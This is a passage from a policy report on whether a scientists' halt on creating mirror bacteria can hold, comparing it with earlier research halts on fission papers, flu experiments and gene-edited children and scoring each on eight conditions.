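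An early law could, however, set the wrong limits. Legislators might ban harmless drug research, as Zhu fears, or permit a component that later proves decisive. Companies could then build businesses on that component and defend it as legal. At the Geneva debate, Anna Koivuniemi of Google DeepMind favoured "adaptive governance", meaning oversight that can keep up when technology moves faster than lawmakers can draft laws. Kalra and colleagues reply that adaptation gives little protection against mirror life, because regulators would have few reliable warning signs of when to adapt. By the time the first organism exists, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

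These arguments apply to different parts of the problem. A law against making a self-reproducing mirror organism is unlikely to block useful work, because no known use requires one. If the danger turned out to be small, the law would have done very little harm and legislators could repeal it. Limits on components depend on disputed facts and will need changing, so it makes more sense for a regulator to set them under powers the law provides. The US National Institutes of Health could revise its recombinant DNA rules every few months because they were guidelines rather than law.

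Such a law would not be enough if the regulator then put off the decision about components, because a ban on the organism alone leaves no buffer between permitted research and mirror bacteria. Cuéllar and colleagues advise policymakers to consult synthetic biologists "early and often" about where to set the limits. They also warn that some scientists may want to protect their own research even if it would enable mirror bacteria, so policymakers need to hear from civil society groups, ethicists and industry too.

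Officials could also act without a new law. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will government agencies in the U.S., EU or UK classify mirror biology* is about whether, by the end of 2030, agencies there will bring the field under "dual-use" oversight, meaning extra scrutiny of research that could do both good and harm. For example, an American agency could add mirror biology to its existing categories, or the European Commission could put mirror materials under export controls. This would be quicker than passing a law, but it might not cover privately funded work inside a country.

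### How would anyone notice a breach?

A serious attempt to build a mirror cell would normally leave signs, because it would need money, specialised materials and a team with unusual skills. Grant records, publications, job advertisements and orders for materials might each show part of it, and the people doing the work would know more than those records show. The lack of any known attempt is therefore fairly reassuring while the work needs large teams in a small field, but it will become less reassuring as the tools get cheaper and more people can use them.

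Violations are hard to detect because legitimate research leaves similar signs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 laboratories make mirror molecules for ordinary purposes and one more is trying to build a mirror organism. A monitoring system has a 90% chance of flagging the laboratory breaking the halt, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would raise about ten false alarms and at most one real one.

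Those alarms could still be useful if somebody followed them up, since questioning eleven laboratories is much easier than questioning 201. But under a voluntary halt nobody has the authority to insist on answers. A law could grant that authority and protect employees who report what they have seen. Inspectors would need an international agreement to enter laboratories in other countries. Kalra and colleagues recommend monitoring and verification alongside scientific cooperation, partly because openness makes governments less likely to misjudge each other's work.

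The vague line also makes breaches harder to detect, because monitors need to know what counts as one. If a laboratory announced that it had made one of the disputed components, some scientists would call it a breach and others would call it a useful advance in drug research.

Finding the organism would be a very late warning. The UN board warns that existing public-health tools might not detect mirror life, according to the United Nations University. The signatories support research on detecting mirror bacteria, and early discovery might help to limit an outbreak. But Kalra and colleagues expect containment and defence to be difficult or impossible by then, and they want governments to treat countermeasures only as a limited fallback. Monitoring would be most useful while researchers were still working on components, but they have not yet agreed what should be forbidden at that stage.

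## When have other halts by scientists held, and when have they broken?

Nobody is known to have tried to break the halt on mirror bacteria, so its strength is hard to judge. Nuclear physicists, flu researchers and geneticists also tried to hold back when some of their colleagues wanted to go ahead. The physicists stopped publishing but continued the research. The flu researchers paused certain experiments, and the geneticists held off from one medical use of their work.

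### Szilard's appeal

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A particle called a neutron would hit an atom, which would release more than one neutron, and those would hit further atoms. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists working on anything dangerous should share their results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*.

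Leading British physicists thought Leo Szilard's chain reaction would not work, suspected him of wanting to profit from the patent, and thought secrecy had no place in science. They had some reason to doubt the reaction. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace (2014), in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that the patent relied on a nuclear process that nobody then knew to exist.

In January 1939 physicists in America learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom, a process called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons, Szilard's chain reaction was possible. Szilard had by then moved to New York, and he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction,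 while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

The first atomic bomb was six years away, but nobody could have known that. Fermi, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and the leading French group all thought a bomb would take many years, if it was possible at all. They imagined a device containing tons of natural uranium, and they were right that this would not make a practical weapon. Nobody had yet seriously considered the materials that were later used to make one.

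On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the Paris group. According to Weart's summary, he wrote that perhaps someone should take steps to prevent publication, that he and his colleagues had decided nothing yet, and that he would cable if they did. In reminiscences published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered making a more definite proposal, that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons.

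Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie. He mentioned his own work on fission and said nothing about secrecy. Weeks went by without a cable, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

### Why Joliot-Curie refused

The Columbia physicists had made the same discovery independently. They finished writing it up on 15 March 1939, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then argued for keeping the results secret. Fermi hated the idea but said he would accept the majority's wish, and he asked the journal to hold the papers.

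When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which would determine whether a chain reaction could keep going.

On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and friend of one of Joliot-Curie's collaborators, cabled Paris with a proper plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to record who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

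The plan needed the agreement of only a few laboratories and journals, and most agreed within days. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. A group in Washington that had also detected neutrons agreed to withhold future papers. Szilard's circle brought in John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important American physics paper before it appeared. Even Bohr agreed, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that physicists could keep important results from military experts.

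Joliot-Curie discussed the cable at length with his collaborators and refused. Weart reports several reasons that the French gave at the time or remembered later. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

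An American news service had mistakenly reported that the Washington group was first to see the neutrons that mattered, when it had seen a different and harmless kind. The French cited this story when they cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but had come too late.

The US government's official history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, explains the refusal more simply, attributing it to a letter sent to *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart's account is probably more reliable, because he worked from the cables and from interviews with people on both sides. It also suggests that the refusal was not inevitable, since Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

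On 7 April the French sent the journal *Nature* their estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but their paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two others to the War Office. The paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences. The Columbia group gave up the halt and let its own papers appear.

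Weart concludes that the attempt came "within an inch of success" and then "failed disastrously". "Failed disastrously" is probably too strong. Physicists in several countries were already asking whether a chain reaction was possible, and a German or Soviet laboratory could have counted the neutrons itself. An agreement in April 1939 might have delayed such work by some months, but it would not have hidden fission, which physicists already knew about.

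### The journals succeed in 1940

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing work on fission. Scientists in the United States, which was still neutral, kept publishing much as before. Szilard urged a new government committee to act. He pointed out that young physicists without a reputation would lose more by not publishing, and suggested paying them extra. In April 1940 an admiral at one of the committee's meetings suggested that the physicists could censor themselves.

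By then some physicists had started to withhold their results. Szilard held back a paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back his doctoral thesis. Fermi and the same student had found that carbon was suitable for controlling the neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret too, but he complied when a senior colleague at Columbia eventually asked him to. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper describing what he did not realise was the easiest route to a bomb.

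This informal system depended on authors recognising that their work was dangerous. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a result that revealed the first and most essential step of the route Turner had described, because they had not seen its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already setting up a more reliable system for reviewing papers before publication. He wrote to the editors of scientific journals and asked them to send him any paper they had doubts about printing. He circulated each one to a small committee of scientists, who advised the editor whether to publish it. Authors whose papers the committee held back could expect them to appear later, with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Many of the withheld papers, including those on the discovery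 of plutonium, were printed in *Physical Review* in April 1946 (APS News, 2024).

Breit had no legal power over anyone, but within weeks his committee controlled what American journals published about fission. The Smyth Report congratulates the country's scientists on their "complete cooperation". German troops were overrunning France at the time, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. The scheme also relied on goodwill alone for only a short time, because most American physicists soon joined war research of some kind and editors had almost no papers to refer to the committee.

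### What the silence revealed

American scientists were open about keeping their research secret. TIME reported that two national scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that *Physical Review* had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice.

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the armed forces, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He knew what to expect in them because he had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits without any neutron hitting it. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* describes how he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume.

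Flyorov was right, but people easily overrate the effect of his letter. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Soviet leaders had better evidence from spies. The historian David Holloway explains in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that a British report showing a bomb was feasible had reached Moscow in October 1941. Soviet officials did nothing at first, partly because the German army was approaching the city and the head of the secret police suspected a trick. Information about German work then reached Stalin by another route, and in September 1942 he signed an order, drafted by a senior physicist, to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible.

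The silence was therefore probably a minor cause of the Soviet bomb project. It still shows a weakness in withholding papers, because an expert can learn something from their absence. If the physicists had kept publishing harmless work on the same subjects, the gap would have been harder to notice.

### Did secrecy delay the bomb or prevent it?

The failed plan of 1939 delayed a few American papers by some weeks. Breit's scheme achieved more, most importantly by keeping Fermi's result on carbon out of print. German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it would not work in a reactor, and turned to a much rarer material, of which they never obtained enough. They might have discovered the error if Fermi's result had been published. Weart says only that publication might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

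Germany's failure to build a bomb had other causes too. Holloway mentions a divided scientific community and the possibility that Werner Heisenberg, its leading physicist, was never eager to build one. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, blame poor priorities and organisation. Secrecy may have helped to prevent a German bomb, but nobody can show that it was decisive.

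The censorship did not stop the Soviet Union from testing its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. The war and a shortage of uranium explain much of that gap. Spying shortened it by between six months and two years, according to scholarship summarised in the Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014). Some useful papers had also been published before the censorship began. Holloway says that when two Soviet physicists calculated how much uranium a bomb would need, they relied heavily on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee in Britain, had been unsure whether to publish.

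No one in the American scheme gave up the capability itself, either. Breit's committee kept papers from potential enemies while members of the same circle worked on reactors and, later, the bomb. The signatories of the 2024 warning, by contrast, are trying to stop everyone, including themselves. The fission case is good evidence that scientists will stop publishing in an emergency, but weak evidence that they will stop the research.

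Fermi objected that publication is basic to the morality of science. Others made the more practical point that secrecy burdens the side that imposes it. In a September 1945 memorandum, which Grace reproduces, Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American war research, told President Truman that scientific secrets could not be kept from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. Bush was arguing about peacetime policy, so his point does not count against withholding Turner's paper while Germany was winning the war. But temporary secrecy can be hard to end. Wellerstein describes how self-censorship by individuals grew into control by journals, then by a civilian agency and finally by the army. The people who set up the early stages expected the secrecy to be temporary, but much of it became permanent.

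### A 60-day pause on flu research

The flu researchers paused only after they already had the capability. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus that raised concern about how easily it could spread. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out important details.

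On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop work of this kind for 60 days to give governments and the public time to discuss it. Few laboratories did such research, and the heads of the main ones signed. They agreed to give up two months of experiments, and the most disputed ones were already finished. No signatory is known to have broken the pause.

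The pause lasted about a year because the discussion took much longer than 60 days. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured extending the pause and eventually publishing both papers in full. Leaving out details had proved impractical because nobody had a workable way to give the full text to the health officials and scientists who needed it while keeping it from everyone else. Szilard's plan to exchange manuscripts would have faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

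In March, after seeing revised versions, the American advisory board reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before publishing, which he did under protest. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

For its last seven months, the pause held back new experiments but not the results that had caused the alarm. In January 2013 the researchers declared it over in countries that had decided on their rules. They argued that a dangerous virus might emerge naturally and that scientists had a duty to prepare for it. Researchers with American funding had to wait a little longer, until the government published its conditions.

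### When the government controls the money

The next American pause came from the government. In 2014 laboratory workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Neither incident involved the disputed flu research, but they damaged confidence in laboratory safety. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in certain ways, and asked researchers already funded for such work to pause voluntarily.

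This pause required no agreement among scientists, and openly defying it would have put a laboratory's grants at risk. It stopped 21 projects, but the NIH allowed ten of them to continue over the next three years. This suggests either that the pause was defined too broadly or that exemptions were too easy to get. Critics of the pause favoured the first explanation, because some of the projects were meant to help with vaccines and treatments.

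The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new system began requiring a panel of government experts to review proposals for the riskiest work before any agency funded it. Officials later approved projects in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories. The public learned of this from a news report in 2019, and some scientists complained that the government had not explained its reasons or named the reviewers.

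In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until then. He also ended American funding for such research in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and asked for a plan to cover work that receives no federal money. That summer the NIH identified more than 40 projects that might fall under the suspension. The September 2025 deadline passed without a replacement policy.

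As in 2012, a temporary suspension was lasting longer than planned, but for a different reason. The flu researchers had extended their own pause while others debated. In 2025 the researchers were waiting for officials to write rules on which work they could resume.

The 2012 pause delayed some experiments by a year and is not known to have prevented any permanently. The funding pause delayed others by up to three years. It may have prevented some altogether, since researchers who lose their funding often move on, but nobody can count the proposals scientists never wrote. Neither pause stopped anyone with private or foreign funding who was willing to ignore the appeal. The pauses had a more lasting effect on procedure, since the US government had no special review for funding such projects before 2012.

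In 2014, scientists split openly over experiments that create potential pandemic germs. The Cambridge Working Group called for limits on these experiments until someone had properly assessed the risks. Scientists for Science replied that laboratories could do the work safely and that it was essential for understanding disease. People who hold this second view regard the pauses as mistakes that slowed preparation for a natural pandemic. A pause could do that in principle, though it is hard to point to a vaccine or treatment that arrived late because of the one in 2012. Their complaint is stronger against the later suspensions, which lasted longer and included work less clearly connected to the original concern.

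### A condition without a judge

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. By 2015 it was close to being possible. The editing tool CRISPR was cheap and widely available, and in April of that year Chinese researchers reported using it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. The main thing missing was evidence that it would be safe.

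In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on human gene editing in Washington with the US National Academy of Medicine. The organisers said it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to create a child until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the particular use. Laboratory research could continue, even on embryos, as long as nobody started a pregnancy.

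Scientists gave up little by accepting this, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. But many more people had to comply than in the flu case, since any skilled biologist with the help of a fertility clinic might be able to break the halt. The statement also did not say who would decide when there was a consensus, which Alta Charo later criticised.

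### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had been trying to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had. Doctors could already safely prevent the father from passing HIV to a child, so the editing exposed the girls to risks for very little benefit.

He did not see himself as rejecting ethics. In the same week, a journal published ethical principles that he and his colleagues had written for this kind of work, though it later retracted them. The summit's conditions were loose enough that someone could persuade himself he had met them. He had also told several American scientists about his plans. Some of them objected, but he went ahead, and because none of them raised the alarm publicly, nobody else had a chance to stop him.

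The announcement came just before a second international summit, in Hong Kong, where scientists condemned the work. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate who had chaired the first summit, called the episode a failure of self-regulation. He Jiankui's university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. The court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethical approval, and it punished the colleagues too. By then a third child with edited genes had been born. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited human embryo.

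He Jiankui's punishment may have discouraged imitators. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he wanted to implant edited embryos in women. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. His case is encouraging because he announced his plan before acting on it, which gave officials time to respond. He Jiankui was released from prison in 2022 and soon returned to research on gene editing.

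### From an appeal to a moratorium

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on creating children with edited genes. They included Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, and two inventors of CRISPR editing, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. They proposed that no country allow the practice for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, provided it gave public notice, consulted internationally and had broad agreement among its citizens.

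This was clearer than the 2015 statement because it included a date and named national governments as the ones to decide. Governments never adopted it as a joint agreement, though many had their own bans. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues surveyed the rules and found that 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions. They found no country that expressly permitted it. Since 2015, the US Congress has used its spending bills to prevent the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do this.

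In May 2025 three organisations that represent researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their members treat patients by editing cells in ways that children do not inherit, so they had a commercial reason to keep the public from confusing the two. This helps to explain why an industry would ask for a ban, but it does not make their concern about safety less genuine.

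Several start-ups have nevertheless announced plans to work on heritable editing. Preventive, based in San Francisco, said in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe. Its reported backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Manhattan Genomics, a New York company originally called the Manhattan Project, wants to correct mutations that cause disease. Both companies have said they will begin with research, which the calls for a moratorium would mostly allow. The halt will be tested if one of them decides the technique is ready, because it would then have investors to repay and a reason to look for a country that permits it.

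Scientists' restraint did not prevent the first births of gene-edited children, which came only three years after the Washington summit, but it has probably delayed others. No further births were publicly known by the time of the 2025 call, although CRISPR had become cheaper and more precise. It is uncertain how much the norm contributed, since national laws, the threat of prison and doubts about safety also discouraged such births. The effects of the editing on the three children are also unclear, because the Chinese authorities have protected their privacy.

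Some people who oppose reckless editing also oppose a moratorium. Baltimore said that the summit's organisers had avoided the word "moratorium" because they did not want a firm rule that would be hard to reverse. Jennifer Doudna, another inventor of CRISPR editing, did not sign the 2019 call and preferred strict regulation. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that people have a moral duty to pursue research that could spare children from serious disease. Testing embryos does not help the few couples who can have only affected children.

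Those couples have the strongest claim against a halt, but a moratorium on pregnancies need not delay the laboratory work that would eventually help them. It would deprive them of a treatment only once there was good evidence that editing is safe, and that evidence would remove the main reason for withholding it. A fixed ten-year term could continue past that point unless governments agreed to review the evidence before 2035.

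## Which conditions separate halts that hold from halts that fail?

Scientists who announce a halt leave behind letters, minutes and complaints from colleagues, so historians can work out what happened. Most technologies that people chose not to build left much less evidence. A few researchers have looked for such cases to learn when people give up a technology they could have built.

### Technologies that nobody built

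Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, describes some of these cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust". No one built the bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Governments started or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. People in England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

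Maas's longer list had about 160 candidates. In online comments, he said that many needed much more investigation and that his ratings of how strong the restraint had been were subjective. Some projects ended because of cost, infighting or doubts that the technology would work, and he attributes only a few to real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion.

Some of his examples may not be restraint, because people who abandon a poor product have not resisted a temptation. American drivers, for example, may have turned away from electric cars because early batteries stored little energy. This is a simpler explanation than his, which is partly that petrol cars seemed more masculine.

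AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers brainstorm, ask other people and search the literature, then choose promising candidates. This is a good way to find examples of restraint, but it reveals little about how common restraint is. By October 2023, *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three cases that AI Impacts had investigated and eleven it had not, including airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

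In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. He thinks social disapproval can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support it. Scientists seem to have the most influence early, when a field is small and a few prominent people set its tone.

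A prominent person can also end a halt. Researchers published one or two papers a year on geoengineering before 2006 because the subject was taboo, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation*. Then Paul Crutzen, a leading atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Biologists' disapproval of mirror bacteria could end just as easily if a respected colleague changed sides.

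Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but it is unclear who could collect that money. Harrison spent only two to four hours on each case in a later survey, *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), and warns that he may have missed important factors. This research is therefore more useful for suggesting conditions than for showing how much each one matters.

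### What makes a halt easier to keep

Anders Sandberg, one of the philosophers who described the unilateralist's curse, has compared attempts to restrict products from margarine to blinding lasers. He finds in *Differential Technology Development* that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides and enforces. Bans tend to fail under the opposite conditions. Maas adds that restraint is easier when the route to a technology is long and offers nothing profitable along the way. These findings and others from arms control suggest eight conditions.

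Halts hold more easily when the research is still far from feasible, because nobody yet has a product, staff or customers to defend. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than stopping its spread once the designs and skills exist.

A halt is also easier to keep when few people could break it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that arms control is harder to sustain when many actors can get a technology and when one defection gives others a reason to follow. A high cost of entry keeps the number of actors low. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but people could easily copy the code. Governments could not keep the general principles of nuclear weapons secret, but they could restrict the materials and equipment needed to build them.

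A halt is less likely to hold when the technology promises a large benefit, because people will give up more and take greater risks to get it. England once banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial technology to itself, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that this largely failed. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that chemical and biological weapons were easier to give up because they are unreliable and hard to control. The ban on human cloning has held, in Sandberg's view, simply because so few people want to do it. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* mentions some would-be cloners, including those behind a project associated with a religious sect, but finds no good reason to believe that they succeeded.

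People will accept a ban more readily if a substitute offers the same benefits, because they then have less to gain from the banned activity. Petroleum products, for example, made whale oil unnecessary.

For a halt to hold, researchers also need to know where the line is, and somebody has to notice when someone crosses it. Colleagues who know about a breach may not report it. Greely (2019) treats the silence of scientists who knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing as a harder problem than punishing him. Governments can sometimes control something easier to see than the activity itself. In 2006 the United States barred banks and credit card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Some people got round the rule, but Sandberg thinks it kept an American online market from growing.

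The remaining condition is whether the harm would also fall on whoever breaks the halt. This can change the whole structure of the choice.

### Fear, greed and shared harm

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to stop work on a technology or go ahead. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. At first, a country that goes ahead alone gains a large advantage over its rival.

| | B stops | B goes ahead |
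|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A goes ahead** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by going ahead. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B stops, and 1 instead of 0 if B goes ahead. B faces the same choice, so both go ahead and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to stop is unlikely to hold here unless somebody can enforce it, because each side gains by breaking it.

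Now suppose the technology might also cause a disaster that would hurt both countries, whichever built it. In the next table, each country loses 3, the expected harm, whenever one or both go ahead.

| | B stops | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −3, B gets 2 |
| **A goes ahead** | A gets 2, B gets −3 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

If B stops, A now prefers to stop too, because 3 is better than 2. But if A expects B to go ahead, A will also go ahead, because −2 is better than −3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, though any of them might leave to chase a hare. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) explains that players in a prisoner's dilemma defect out of both fear and greed, while those in a stag hunt defect only out of fear. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan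 Trap* (2025) that a race to build superintelligent AI would have this structure.

The game changes once the shared harm is greater than the gain from breaking the halt alone, which in this example is 5 − 3, or 2. After that, the countries mainly need to trust each other. If A thinks B will stop with probability *q*, then

*value of stopping = 3q − 3(1 − q) = 6q − 3*

*value of going ahead = 2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2*

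Stopping is better if *q* is more than one half, so A has to think that B is more likely to stop than not.

Trust is harder to maintain in a larger group. Suppose A faces three other countries, each with an independent 90% chance of stopping, and even one of them going ahead would do as much damage as B did. The chance that all three stop is 73%, so A should stop as well. With nine other countries, the chance falls to 39%, and A has reason to go ahead even though it would prefer that every country stop.

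Mirror bacteria may be an easier case than a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to stop only if the other does. One side's mirror bacteria would not protect it from the other's and would add another chance of escape, so it would prefer to stop whatever the other did.

But people act on the harm they expect. A government that estimated the shared harm at 1 instead of 3 would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. A group that wanted to cause the disaster would not count it as a drawback at all. Think Global Health says it is hard to imagine most people wanting such an indiscriminate weapon, but makes an exception for extremists who want to do as much harm as possible.

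### Five halts compared

The table shows how mirror bacteria and four earlier halts score on the eight conditions, as things stood when scientists first asked their colleagues to hold back. A score of 2 means a condition favoured the halt, 1 that it was mixed, and 0 that it worked against the halt. The physicists' halt covered only publication, so the scores in that column are for a halt on publishing results, not on building a bomb.

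| Condition | Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Fission papers, 1939 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Flu experiments, 2012 | Gene-edited children, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from feasible | 2: probably a decade or more away | 0: laboratories already had results | 0: the technique worked | 0: two laboratories had done it | 1: close, but not shown to be safe |
| Few capable actors | 2: nobody yet | 1: few laboratories, but in rival countries | 1: several groups, with more joining | 2: few laboratories | 0: many biologists, with a clinic's help |
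| High cost of entry | 2: $500 million or more for a fast programme | 0: ordinary physics equipment | 0: ordinary biology equipment | 1: a specialised laboratory | 0: cheap editing tools |
| Small prize | 2: few practical uses | 0: scientific credit and funds for nuclear power | 0: a new field and soon an industry | 1: credit and knowledge, but no product | 1: fame, and a treatment few couples need |
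| Good substitutes | 2: chemists can make mirror drugs | 1: dated manuscripts could protect credit | 0: no comparable way to copy chosen genes | 1: other flu research, though people dispute how much it can replace | 2: embryo testing for most couples |
| Harm reaches the violator | 2: everyone would be at risk | 1: an enemy might use the results | 2: laboratory staff would be exposed first | 2: a pandemic could reach any country | 0: the risk falls mainly on the child |
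| Recognisable line | 1: clear for the organism, disputed for components | 1: clear subject, but hard to tell which results mattered | 2: two listed classes of experiment | 1: clear for the disputed studies, vague beyond them | 2: starting a pregnancy |
| Visible breaches | 1: a large project leaves signs, but so does ordinary research | 2: publication is public | 1: no inspections, but colleagues might hear | 1: a small field, but no inspections | 0: easy to hide until a birth |
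| **Total out of 16** | **14** | **6** | **6** | **9** | **6** |
| **What happened** | No known breach, but little temptation | Collapsed within weeks | Held for seven months | Held for about a year | Broken within three years |

Other people's scores could reasonably differ from many of these by a point. For example, Zadeh reports that George Church thinks a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work on mirror biology. But starting is much easier than finishing, and in November 2026 Glickstein still estimated that mirror life was ten to 30 years away.

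The total scores do not predict the outcomes very well. The halts on fission papers, recombinant DNA and gene-edited children all score 6, but the first collapsed almost at once, the second held until its planned review, and the third lasted three years before someone broke it.

A likely reason is that the eight conditions leave out how much people must give up for a halt. The recombinant DNA letter asked for a pause of a few months with a meeting at the end, so scientists knew when they might be able to resume their experiments. The physicists' plan had no end date, and nobody had the job of deciding when gene editing had met its conditions. A short halt can hold under pressures that would end a long one. The halt on mirror bacteria has no end date either, so it depends more on the eight conditions.

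Adding up the scores also assumes that strengths can make up for weaknesses. They did not for gene editing. The halt had a clear boundary and most couples had an alternative, but one scientist with a cheap tool and a willing clinic was enough to break the halt.

Physicists tried twice to withhold papers on fission, which comes close to an experiment. The 1939 plan failed, but American editors succeeded in 1940. By then a paper might help an enemy in an actual war, and only Americans needed to cooperate. This supports the idea that the number of actors and the harm to the violator matter, although both changed at once. The earlier attempt may also have helped. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Katja Grace of AI Impacts concluded that Leo Szilard had at best limited or ambiguous success, but that his efforts probably contributed to the later censorship.

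The score of 14 applies to the whole organism. The disputed components of a mirror cell would score perhaps half that, because they are closer to being feasible, might be valuable to drug companies and would not harm the people who made them. If the conditions correctly predict which halts fail, this halt will weaken first for those components.

### How far to trust the comparison

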